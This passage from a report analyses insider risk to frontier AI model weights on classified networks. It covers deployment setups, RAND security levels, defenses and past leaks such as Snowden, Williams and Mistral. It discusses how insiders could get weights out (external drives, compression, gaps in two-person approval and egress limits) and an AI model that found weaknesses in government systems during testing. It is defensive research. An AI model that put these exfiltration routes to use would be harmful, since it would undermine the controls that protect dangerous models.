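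**The developer's cloud service.** OpenAI describes its classified deployment as "cloud-only". The people able to copy the weights would be the OpenAI engineers who install and maintain the model, and any data-center staff who could read its storage. OpenAI also says that cleared engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". They can do most of that work without reading the weight file, so counting them would not show how many people could copy it.

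OpenAI's terms limit the number of places where its weights are stored. The company does not put its models on edge devices, which are machines in the field that run a model locally. Each device would need its own copy of the weights, and an army could lose the device. The restriction has little effect on the Pentagon for now. A Google researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow for something like a drone. OpenAI also said in March that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would not use its services without a new agreement.

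**A cloud provider's classified region** is a group of data centers that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft reserves for classified work. The developer delivers the model, and the provider's cleared administrators keep it running. These administrators are the closest match to Edward Snowden among the people described here. Whether they can read the weights depends on the provider's encryption and access rules. With Gemini on Google's own cloud, Google would be both the developer and the provider.

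Some developers reach classified users through an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into its own software. Anthropic used the data analytics company Palantir, according to Built In. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software, more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and appeared only in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for targeting and other tasks, has since moved to other models, including ChatGPT and Grok.

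An integrator's engineers can copy a model's weights only if their company hosts the model. If their software sends requests to a model in someone else's data center, they are ordinary users who reach it through an API. The public record doesn't show which arrangement Palantir had. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's only role in a deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or a primary contractor, so a contractor might receive the weights themselves.

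After delivery, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court it had no visibility into its deployed models either. Anthropic's employees therefore cannot steal the government's copy from the government's machines, but Anthropic would also have no way of noticing if somebody else did. OpenAI's engineers would have a chance of noticing a similar theft, because they keep running their own safety software.

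An agency can also run a model on air-gapped servers, which are machines in its own building with no connection to any outside network. The agency's own administrators, perhaps only a handful of people, can then copy the weights, but they also have physical custody of the drives. The total number of people with access grows as more offices install their own servers. One team of administrators could run a cloud region that serves twenty offices, while a server in each office would need someone at all twenty.

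Once a company such as Reflection AI, a start-up that set out to build open-weight models, publishes a model, the weights are no longer secret. Stealing a copy from a government agency would matter only if the agency had a different version, such as one it had fine-tuned to refuse less or received before publication. The damage would then depend on how much that version differed from the public one.

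The Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relies on MIT Technology Review. Until now the models could be used to process such material but not be trained on it. The training would take place in accredited data centers, each holding a copy of the model. Company staff would need clearances to enter and would do so only in rare cases.

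This plan would make the weights more dangerous to lose, because a model can sometimes repeat what it learned in training. The file would be a partial record of surveillance reports or battlefield assessments as well as a capable model. That weakens the earlier point about motives, that a journalist would learn nothing from a file of numbers. A leaker who wanted to expose secrets might see some use in a model that could repeat them.

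Training also gives people more reason to handle the weights file. An engineer can run a finished model through an interface that never exposes its weights, but training continually changes the weights and usually saves intermediate versions, each of which somebody could copy. But the finished model would presumably be classified itself, so the developer could not keep a copy on its ordinary systems.

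### The developer's own copy

With that exception, every proprietary model on a government network has a counterpart at the company that trained it. The developer's copy may be easier to steal, and most of the people who could take it do not have security clearances. Anthropic has a top secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. This lets the company take part in classified work, but it does not clear everyone on its staff.

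The rate of about 7 mass disclosures per 100 million person-years is for people with clearances, so it does not directly apply to these employees. They may leak more often, because the government has not vetted them, or less often, because they own shares in the company and would be giving away its main asset. There is no good reason to assume the two effects cancel out.

If a company keeps a copy of its permissive model and delivers another to a classified network, the deployment adds that network's administrators to the people at the company who can already copy the weights. The government deployment is therefore responsible for only part of the risk of a leak.

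### New versions and retired copies

The number of people who handle a weight file also depends on how often a company replaces it. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model the way companies patch ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it completely replaces the old one. Somebody therefore has to move another full weight file onto the network for each upgrade.

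The Pentagon wants several vendors partly because it expects the leading model to change often. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the lead changes every month, "maybe every week". If four companies each delivered a new model every quarter to both a secret and a top secret network, administrators would make 32 transfers a year (own arithmetic, with invented numbers). Large transfers would then look routine, and routine transfers gave Snowden cover for his copying.

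Model weights that are no longer in use are also a risk. Michael said in September 2026 that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to others, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Moving users to another model does not delete the Claude Gov weights, which may remain on servers and in backups. Anthropic has no access to those machines, so it cannot confirm that the weights have been erased. A forgotten backup is easier to steal than a model in daily use because nobody notices when someone accesses it.

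The change of vendors probably increased the number of targets too. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks. Now Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have agreements for the same kind of work. With one copy of each, there would be three weight files instead of one, each with its own maintenance staff unless a single cloud provider hosts them all.

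### How many people have copy access

Neither OpenAI's description of its agreement nor the California court's account of how Anthropic delivers its models includes the number of copies or the number of people who can read them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that four companies each have a model on one secret and one top secret network, and that 25 people can copy the weights from each of these eight deployments. That is 200 people, or one for every 10,000 of GenAI.mil's weekly users. With ten times as many people per deployment, it would be 2,000, or one for every 1,000 users (own arithmetic). This compares only the sizes of the groups, since most GenAI.mil users are on an unclassified platform and may never use the classified deployments.

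The example leaves out the developers' own staff, and it counts people more than once if they maintain several models. Its total also depends on what "able to copy" means. The count should include administrators who can't read the weights but can give themselves permission to, and anyone who can approve a change to the access rules without a second person's agreement.

Even a company's own list of authorized people would probably omit some who can copy the weights. Snowden and Joshua Schulte both had access beyond their official permissions, so a security team would need to check which accounts can open the weight file and who knows those accounts' passwords.

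## Why model weights are harder to remove than documents

A person who can copy a model's weights still has to get them off the network or out of the building. This is usually harder than removing documents, because the file is large and a partial copy is worth little. But insiders have already taken more data than a frontier model contains, and the file's size slows a thief only if something limits how quickly data can leave.

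### What a thief has to take

A document keeps its value in almost any form, so a leaker can retype it, photograph it, print it or remember the one sentence that matters. Even if the leaker is caught after ten documents, those ten have already leaked.

An insider has to take weights out electronically, and generally has to take most of them. RAND doubted that 1 percent of a model's weights would be of much use, but was less confident about larger fractions. Many models have a mixture-of-experts design, which combines many smaller networks and runs only a few of them for each token. RAND warned that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

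*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve their models. These secrets are much more like documents than weights are. They are spread across code, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers. The two kinds of secret overlap, since stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

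Weights are easier to steal than documents in one respect, because a thief needs only one set of files, and an administrator who maintains the model already knows where those files are. Edward Snowden spent months searching for and copying documents from many places.

### How large the file is

A model's file size depends on how many parameters (individual weights) it has and how many bits the file uses to store each one:

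file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about one trillion parameters. The table covers a model with exactly one trillion parameters at three levels of precision. It shows the model's size, how many chips with 80 gigabytes of memory are needed just to hold the weights, and how long a copy would take over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, a common office network speed (own arithmetic).

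| Bits per parameter | File size | 80 GB chips | Copying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 | 4.4 hours |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 | 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 1.1 hours |

RAND advises defenders to plan for the smallest of these files even if they store the largest, because 4-bit versions of models still perform decently.

The chips needed to run a model limit who can use a stolen copy, but a leaker doesn't need to own any. He can pass the file to a government or company that does, or post it for anyone willing to rent chips.

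These files are not exceptionally large compared with what insiders have taken before. The CIA estimated that Joshua Schulte took between 180 gigabytes, about a third of the 4-bit file, and 34 terabytes, enough for 17 copies of the 16-bit file. Harold Martin allegedly took 50 terabytes, enough for 25 copies, though part of that was on paper. The House committee gave the number of documents Snowden took but not their size. If they averaged one megabyte each, which is an assumption, they came to 1.5 terabytes (own arithmetic).

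File size would have ruled out only Chelsea Manning's method, which was copying to writable CDs. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, so even the 4-bit file would have filled more than 700 discs (own arithmetic). But pocket-sized drives now hold several terabytes.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5, unrelated to the Pentagon's Impact Levels) by the attackers each level should stop.

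| Level | Attackers it should stop | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | First level designed to stop them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Stricter screening and some monitoring of staff |
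| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

An organization can reach SL2 with good passwords, encryption and guarded data centers and still have no effective defense against a dishonest engineer. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

RAND's SL3 covers a disgruntled employee who acts alone, while an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service is a harder problem that belongs to SL4 or SL5. Such a service can hide its involvement, so an employee could help a foreign state while believing he was working against it. RAND points out that a recruiter can pose as anyone and adapt the story to the employee's beliefs, for example by telling someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft would slow it down.

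The higher levels also require independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL5 also requires protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence, but Snowden and Schulte both took their files from networks that already had to meet such rules.

The levels rest on expert judgment, not measured rates of theft. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

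### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier AI companies broadly at SL3, which would mean their defenses are designed to stop insiders but not states. That may be too high, because SL3 bars even authorized staff from reading the weights directly. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, gave staff full access to the weights. A company would have had to replace those tools to meet the standard.

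The same commentary describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when access provided to a contractor let an unauthorized group reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most advanced models. The reported access let the group use the model, not copy its weights, but the incident shows how a supplier can weaken access controls that the developer maintains well.

A developer's security level describes only its own systems, so it doesn't cover copies of a model hosted elsewhere for government use. Under RAND's SL4, third parties should never have access to the weights, but Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot see it afterwards. Whoever hosts that copy needs a separate security assessment.

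RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force that aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028. The task force has since grown from about 40 participants to more than 50, including decision-makers at AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first released in May 2026, sets out requirements for AI data centers. Companies still have to build the systems, and an essay published by the think tank IFP calls for a national sprint toward SL5.

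### Fewer copies and fewer people

The simplest defense is to keep few copies. At SL3, a developer stores the weights in a small number of central locations, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy. Each location has its own guards, logs and access rules.

This protects only the copies that the security team knows about. RAND lists extra, less secure copies, such as forgotten backups, as a separate way to attack a model. Large services also need many running copies to answer their users.

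Limiting the number of people with access to the weights is hard. RAND suggests that at SL3, at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, at most 50 should work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, but others thought that was neither necessary nor feasible.

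Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, argued in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that few people should have access to the weights. Suppose a chief executive is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees can be trusted and gives them all full access. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is almost two in three. With RAND's limit of 20 people, it would still be about 33 percent (own arithmetic).

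Nevo's 2 percent is a judgment about how far anyone can trust a colleague who might face bribery or extortion over an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars, not a measured leak rate. The record of cleared people suggests a far lower rate. About 1.24 million people held top secret clearances and had access to classified information in 2019, so a 2 percent rate would have meant nearly 25,000 leakers (own arithmetic). Nevo's figure is probably much too high for ordinary cleared staff in an ordinary year, but it is harder to dismiss for a small team that several intelligence services are trying to recruit.

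Two-person approval greatly reduces the risk in this example. If each of 20 people has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two are dishonest is only about 6 percent (own arithmetic), and those two would still have to find each other. RAND applies the rule to copies of the weights and to changes in the software that protects them. SL4 also requires a delay of at least 24 hours before such a change takes effect, so that an intruder who has taken over two employees' accounts cannot approve his own request overnight.

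The calculation assumes that an honest second person would notice a dishonest request. Frequent model updates would make requests routine, and the approver might stop reading them closely. If colleagues share credentials, as some of Snowden's did, one person can both make and approve a request. The two-person rule also fails if the system has an emergency override or lets an administrator open the file without going through the approval software.

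RAND recommends testing these defenses by trying to steal the weights. At SL3, an outside team receives an employee's credentials and acts as a dishonest insider. At SL4, people and software repeatedly try to get information out of the protected environment. The developer can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has a reason to visit and investigate anyone who opens it, though many experts consider these decoys ineffective.

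### Limits on outgoing data

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights and make sending them out impractically slow. In one of RAND's examples, a server releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, sending 500 gigabytes of weights would take more than 140 years (our calculation). Under SL4, hardware enforces the limit, for instance through cables that cannot carry more, and the suggested annual total is about 5 percent of the size of the weights.

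RAND's experts argued heatedly about this defense. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The answer must depend partly on how many people use the model. If two million people each received 30 kilobytes of text a day, or about ten pages, a single installation would send out 60 gigabytes daily. That is more than SL4 would allow a one-terabyte model to send out in a year (this report's arithmetic, with invented usage figures). A classified deployment with a few hundred analysts could work under a much tighter limit.

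Exceptions also add up quickly in RAND's own examples. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, more than the whole 4-bit file (own arithmetic). It is unlikely that all 50 would be compromised, but their combined quota is far above the 1 percent a year that RAND proposes elsewhere in the same passage.

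Large file sizes also protect weights less than they appear to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could compress weights much further than standard practice implies. RAND had already advised defenders to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. Brown and colleagues favor hiding a forensic watermark in the weights, a cheap measure that would help a developer recognize a stolen copy. If every delivered copy had a different mark, the developer might also learn which network it came from. A watermark would not undo a theft, but it could deter an insider who expects to remain anonymous.

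Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker is not physically present, so their results are of little use for judging the risk from an administrator inside the building. RAND recommends disabling USB ports, banning personal devices near the machines and searching the premises for unauthorized equipment. Encrypting the stored weights also helps, because a stolen drive is useless without the key, but an administrator who can start the model may be able to obtain the key.

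Removable media are a particular problem for classified networks. These networks are isolated from the internet, so a new model may have to arrive on a physical drive, and somebody must have permission to connect it. At SL5, RAND would let data leave an isolated network only on devices that hold less than a hundredth of the weights, which for the 4-bit file is about 5 gigabytes, or roughly one DVD (own arithmetic). The drive that brings the model in must hold at least a hundred times that much, so the people who handle deliveries need closer supervision than almost anyone else.

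### Hardware that keeps the weights hidden

Copy limits, approvals and data limits are all meant to stop people who can read the weights from misusing them. Two newer defenses would instead remove the ability to read them.

Confidential computing, which chip makers are adding to AI hardware, protects weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but the computer has to decrypt it before use, and an administrator may be able to read it then. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected area of the chip. The key never leaves that area, which runs only software that the security team has checked and signed. The software returns only the model's answer. In principle, a cloud provider's staff could then operate the machine without being able to read the weights.

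RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for routine use and did not protect against physical attacks on the hardware. It was evidently still unfinished in 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked putting it in place fourth among the field's most important tasks.

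Even perfect chip-based protection would leave some insiders able to steal the weights. Anyone who can get malicious software signed can instruct the chip to release them. The developer also has an unprotected copy at some point, because it has to train the model somewhere.

RAND's most ambitious proposal is a sealed device that holds the weights and never releases them. Banks and internet companies already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to store secret keys and compute with them without revealing them. A version for AI would accept requests and return answers, and it might allow limited fine-tuning. It would have no command for reading out the weights, and its casing would resist attempts to open it. RAND considers this far more robust than its other suggestions because no individual or group could extract the weights through the device's normal functions.

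As far as RAND's researchers knew, nobody had built such a module when they wrote. Designing and building one came eighth in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, so it apparently remained a plan in 2026. The engineering is also hard. A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, so many sealed devices would have to work together at high speed. Developers would also need a safe way to load new versions. A badly designed fine-tuning function could reveal the weights indirectly, which makes this defense harder to combine with the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified material.

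Neither kind of hardware stops authorized users from asking the model harmful questions or distilling it.

### AI models that break into networks

The argument that weights are safer than documents depends heavily on people being able to use a model without being able to copy it. Software flaws can remove that safeguard by giving an ordinary user or an outsider an administrator's powers.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner said of Anthropic's Mythos, "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems", and added that it had taken hours, not weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026).

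In a more restrained account from the Associated Press, which Blaze News also relays, an unnamed US official said that Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive and secure government systems during a testing exercise. Finding weaknesses doesn't mean that anyone exploited them. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and his wording could describe either a complete break-in or a list of flaws that would have made one possible. It's unclear from either account what access the model had at the start, or whether any of the systems host AI models.

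Even on the restrained version, having few administrators gives less protection. If an AI model can find a route from an ordinary account to the weight files, some of the many people who only use the system become potential thieves too. They would still have to get a very large file out, so limits on outgoing data and control of removable media would matter more than before. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. That was the purpose of Project Glasswing, under which the official said the tests took place. How much the tests reduced the danger depends on how many weaknesses the agencies have since fixed.

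## Past leaks of hacking tools and model weights

The closest precedents for a theft of model weights are thefts of software that somebody else can run, such as Joshua Schulte's theft from the CIA. Two other cases involved hacking tools made for Western intelligence services, and both sets of tools spread well beyond the first outsider to obtain them. Model weights have also leaked at least twice, after their developers shared them with outsiders.

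### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the Equation Group, a team of hackers that many researchers suspect is part of the NSA. The Shadow Brokers offered to auction more of the tools but later gave many of them away. *Ghost hackers* (2026), a retrospective on the case, concludes from this that the auction was probably a ruse. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer) for Microsoft Windows. The NSA had known about the flaw for several years without telling Microsoft.

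Four weeks later, hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, and estimates of the damage run as high as $4 billion. The main suspect is the Lazarus Group, a team linked to North Korea. The NotPetya attack used the same exploit in June.

Microsoft had released a fix in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so the exploit did not work on updated computers. A leaked model, however, keeps all its abilities after defenders repair the software flaws it finds, and it can look for others.

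Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. According to Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016), investigators were focusing on the theory that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (2017), the security expert Schneier doubted a similar explanation, that someone had connected the wrong server to an outside network, because that would have been a beginner's mistake. He thought the files might have come from Harold Martin, the contractor who hoarded NSA material at home. Martin can't have published them himself, since the group kept posting after his arrest, but somebody could have copied his collection.

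Others suspected an insider. IBTimes UK relayed a report that the authorities believed a disgruntled former NSA employee, or someone inside the intelligence agencies, was involved. According to *Ghost hackers*, former NSA staff also told two reporters at the time that an insider could have been involved.

If an insider did supply the tools, the case is a fifth mass disclosure, and the rate rises from about 7 to about 8 per 100 million person-years (own arithmetic). The theories about Martin and the remote computer instead involve hoarding and negligence, through which secret software can become public even if nobody with legitimate access wants it to.

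Schneier also argued that a foreign state would not publish files from a spy who was still in danger, because no one would ever spy for it again. He reasoned that any spy who supplied the NSA tools must have been arrested before the first release. By the same logic, a state that recruited an engineer to steal weights would not publish them at least until the engineer was safe or in prison.

Weights are less likely to leak through the kind of negligence Reuters described. Hackers often have to put their tools on outside computers to use them, so copies regularly leave the protected network, while a model can run entirely inside a data center. Hacking tools are also much smaller than weights. A 500-gigabyte weight file is about 140,000 times the size of the WannaCry program, which was 3.64 megabytes (own arithmetic).

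### Peter Williams

The Peter Williams case is a better precedent for the theft of weights, because investigators know who took the files, how he copied them and what he received for them. Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defense contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the intelligence agencies of the United States and its close allies. An Australian, he had previously worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA.

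Between April 2022 and August 2025, Williams stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, by the journalist Zetter, identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which is known for selling exploits to the Russian government.

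Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all the data, logs and activity on it. In July 2025 he told FBI agents that the most likely way to steal code without setting off the company's detection systems was to download it onto a phone or an external drive. He later admitted to stealing the code this way. Isolating the network therefore did little to stop a person who could enter the building and attach a device.

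Zetter reports that Williams agreed to sell the first item for $240,000, the second for $2 million and the eighth for $500,000. He could earn more by updating an exploit after a software maker had blocked it. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received about $1.3 million. Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

In October 2024, two and a half years after Williams first approached Operation Zero, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of the company's code. Trenchant opened an internal investigation and had Williams oversee it. One of his subordinates came under suspicion and lost his job. Williams kept selling and sent the broker the last item days before his first FBI interview. At a second interview in August 2025, agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

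He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The court later ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million in restitution he already owed, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

Like Nathan Laatsch at the Defense Intelligence Agency, Williams was in a position to watch for the kind of theft he was committing. A rule requiring a second person to approve every transfer might have stopped him if that person had not been his subordinate. But such a rule can be hard to apply to the person who runs the company.

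Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products, which Trenchant could sell without government permission. Prosecutors said the exploits were meant exclusively for the US government and select allies. Both can be true, since a company may limit its customers more tightly than the law requires. The lawyer's description would also fit the weights of a commercial AI model, which are valuable and potentially dangerous but not necessarily classified.

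Neither of the main counts used earlier would include Williams's case. One covers mass disclosures, and he made none. The other, Herbig's study of espionage, covers only Americans and ends in 2015. Counts of US clearance holders who betray classified secrets may therefore miss some of the people most like the engineers who handle weights.

Williams estimated that two of the eight items he stole were worth about $35 million, nearly nine times the value of his contracts for all eight (own arithmetic). Even if model weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, a buyer only has to offer enough to persuade one person with access.

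### Where stolen tools go next

Williams continued to supply the Russian broker after he discovered that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code he had sold.

An iPhone-hacking toolkit called Coruna, which had 23 components, spread even further. Over the course of 2025, Google found it being used first by a government customer of a surveillance company, then by Russian spies against Ukrainians, and finally by Chinese criminals to steal money and cryptocurrency. It is unclear how the toolkit moved between these groups, but Google suspects an active market for "second hand" exploits. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* that two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. L3Harris did not respond to his request for comment. No public evidence connects the toolkit to Williams's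 thefts.

These cases weaken the assumption that weights stolen for a foreign state would stay secret. An intelligence service has good reason to keep its copy secret, but a broker can earn more by selling to several customers. Criminals could get a stolen model even if nobody posted it online.

The market for exploits also made Williams's crime easier. Operation Zero advertises what it pays, and in 2023 it raised its offers for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. An engineer with stolen weights might have to find his own buyer and risk approaching an undercover agent, as Laatsch did. He wouldn't have to search if a foreign intelligence service approached him first.

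### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. Meta had intended to give the weights to many outsiders, so the leak is poor evidence about how often a developer's own staff would steal them.

The Mistral leak is more relevant to government deployments because it came from a customer. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it.

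Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He said the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. He did not name the employee or the customer, or say whether the watermark had helped Mistral find them. His account is the main evidence for how the leak happened, and Mistral had an interest in making the model sound unimportant.

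The model was small enough to leak easily. At 4 bits per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes (own arithmetic), which fits on an ordinary memory stick. A trillion-parameter model at the same precision would be about 14 times as large.

An employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers was able to leak Mistral's weights because Mistral had given the customer a copy. Anthropic likewise gives the Pentagon or a contractor a copy of Claude Gov. The people who maintain that copy are probably vetted much more carefully than that employee was, and they would risk a long prison sentence for leaking it. But the Mistral case shows that a developer can lose control of its weights even if its own staff do nothing wrong.

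### The record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues reported that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is consistent with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks if "theft" means taking weights from a developer's own systems, because both leaked copies seem to have come from outsiders who had received them legitimately. The April 2026 breach involving Anthropic's Mythos Preview, described earlier, reportedly let outsiders use the model but not obtain its weights.

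"Publicly confirmed" is a demanding standard, because what hackers took can stay secret even after a hack is discovered. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo of RAND described a hack that began in 2019 with software from the company SolarWinds. The hackers, whom investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence, put hidden entry points into 18,000 organizations and chose more than 200 of them for further attack, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. They went undetected for about 14 months. Even after the hack was discovered, outsiders did not fully learn what had been taken, partly because governments keep such information secret and companies often play down the damage.

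Thefts of model weights could be missing from the public record for the same reasons. The CIA did not notice Schulte's theft until WikiLeaks announced it, and Trenchant apparently learned about Williams's from the FBI. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has published a frontier developer's stolen weights, but much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen any.

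Developers also have model copies that might interest a thief more than the government's copies would. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that companies often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Employees may also have access to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards applied to public models. Anthropic made such a version of Mythos Preview and used it in a virology trial.

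A helpful-only model may refuse even less than one supplied to the Pentagon. Someone who wants to steal a permissive model might therefore do better to target the developer than a classified network. Delaney and colleagues warn that employees or contractors could work with foreign governments or criminal organizations to steal such models.

### Why an insider would take weights

What people take depends on their motives. An insider who works with a government model could take documents about how an agency uses it, or the weights themselves. The table compares these two choices.

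| Motive | Example | What would serve it better |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Snowden, by his own account | Documents |
| Grudge | Schulte, according to prosecutors | Documents against an agency, weights against a developer |
| Status | Teixeira | Documents, unless the audience can run the model |
| Money | Williams | Weights |
| State recruitment | Marta Velazquez, recruited by Cuba | Either, depending on what the state wants |
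| Belief in open models | Possibly the Mistral leaker | Weights |

As argued earlier, documents would serve a protester better than weights. Even someone who complains that the model refuses too little could prove it by copying a few of its answers, which any user can do and which is much easier than leaking the weights. Leaking the weights would also let critics reply that the leaker had given strangers a dangerous tool.

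A grudge could lead someone to leak either documents or model weights. A government administrator who wanted to hurt his own agency would probably leak documents that embarrassed it, because the company that developed the model would bear most of the financial loss from a weight leak. An employee of that company with a grudge against his managers would have more reason to take the weights.

The status a leaker gains depends on whether the audience can use what was leaked. Teixeira's friends could read a classified document as soon as he posted it, but few people have the seven or more specialized chips needed just to hold a trillion-parameter model. Hobbyists could run the leaked Mistral model, which was smaller, and compare it with others, so whoever posted it had an appreciative audience, even if they stayed anonymous.

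Belief in open models has hardly been a motive in past espionage, but people who work in AI have more opportunity to act on it. Someone who thinks everyone should have access to powerful models may see publishing the weights as a public service. They can also act on that belief legally, for example by working for a company that publishes its models. The temptation to leak is probably greatest when a company withholds a model that is clearly better than anything available for free. Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. An employee who disagreed with that decision could have seen it as a reason to leak the weights.

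Money is the simplest motive for stealing weights, since a buyer can use them immediately. It was also the most common motive among the recent offenders in Herbig's study. Williams's case suggests that a high salary is not much protection. Prosecutors said he wanted a more luxurious life and chose the Russian buyer simply because it paid the most. He told the court that he had been depressed, burnt out and short of money, though he acknowledged that depression and burnout had not caused his crimes.

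States can recruit insiders through extortion or ideology as well as money. A state might want documents about a military model to learn what the Pentagon does with it, or the weights so that it can use the model too. Recruiting an engineer to steal the weights makes most sense for a state that has the computers to run the model but can't train a comparable one soon.

Protest is the motive least applicable to leaking model weights, and the most applicable motives mostly lead to secret sales or transfers. Leaving out Manning and Snowden, who both said they wanted to inform the public, would halve the mass disclosure rate to about 3 per 100 million person-years, with an interval of 0.4 to 12 (own arithmetic). This probably cuts the rate too much, because Manning also believed that information should be free, which could be a reason to leak weights. No similar reduction applies to theft for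 money or for a foreign state.

### Whether these cases support a rate

Of the insiders described here, two, Schulte and Williams, stole hacking tools and passed them to outsiders between 2016 and 2025. The number of people who could have copied such tools in that decade isn't public. Cleared people committed known espionage-related offences at a rate of about 40 per 100 million person-years. At that rate, two thefts would require 5 million person-years, or 500,000 people with access to hacking tools for the whole decade (own arithmetic).

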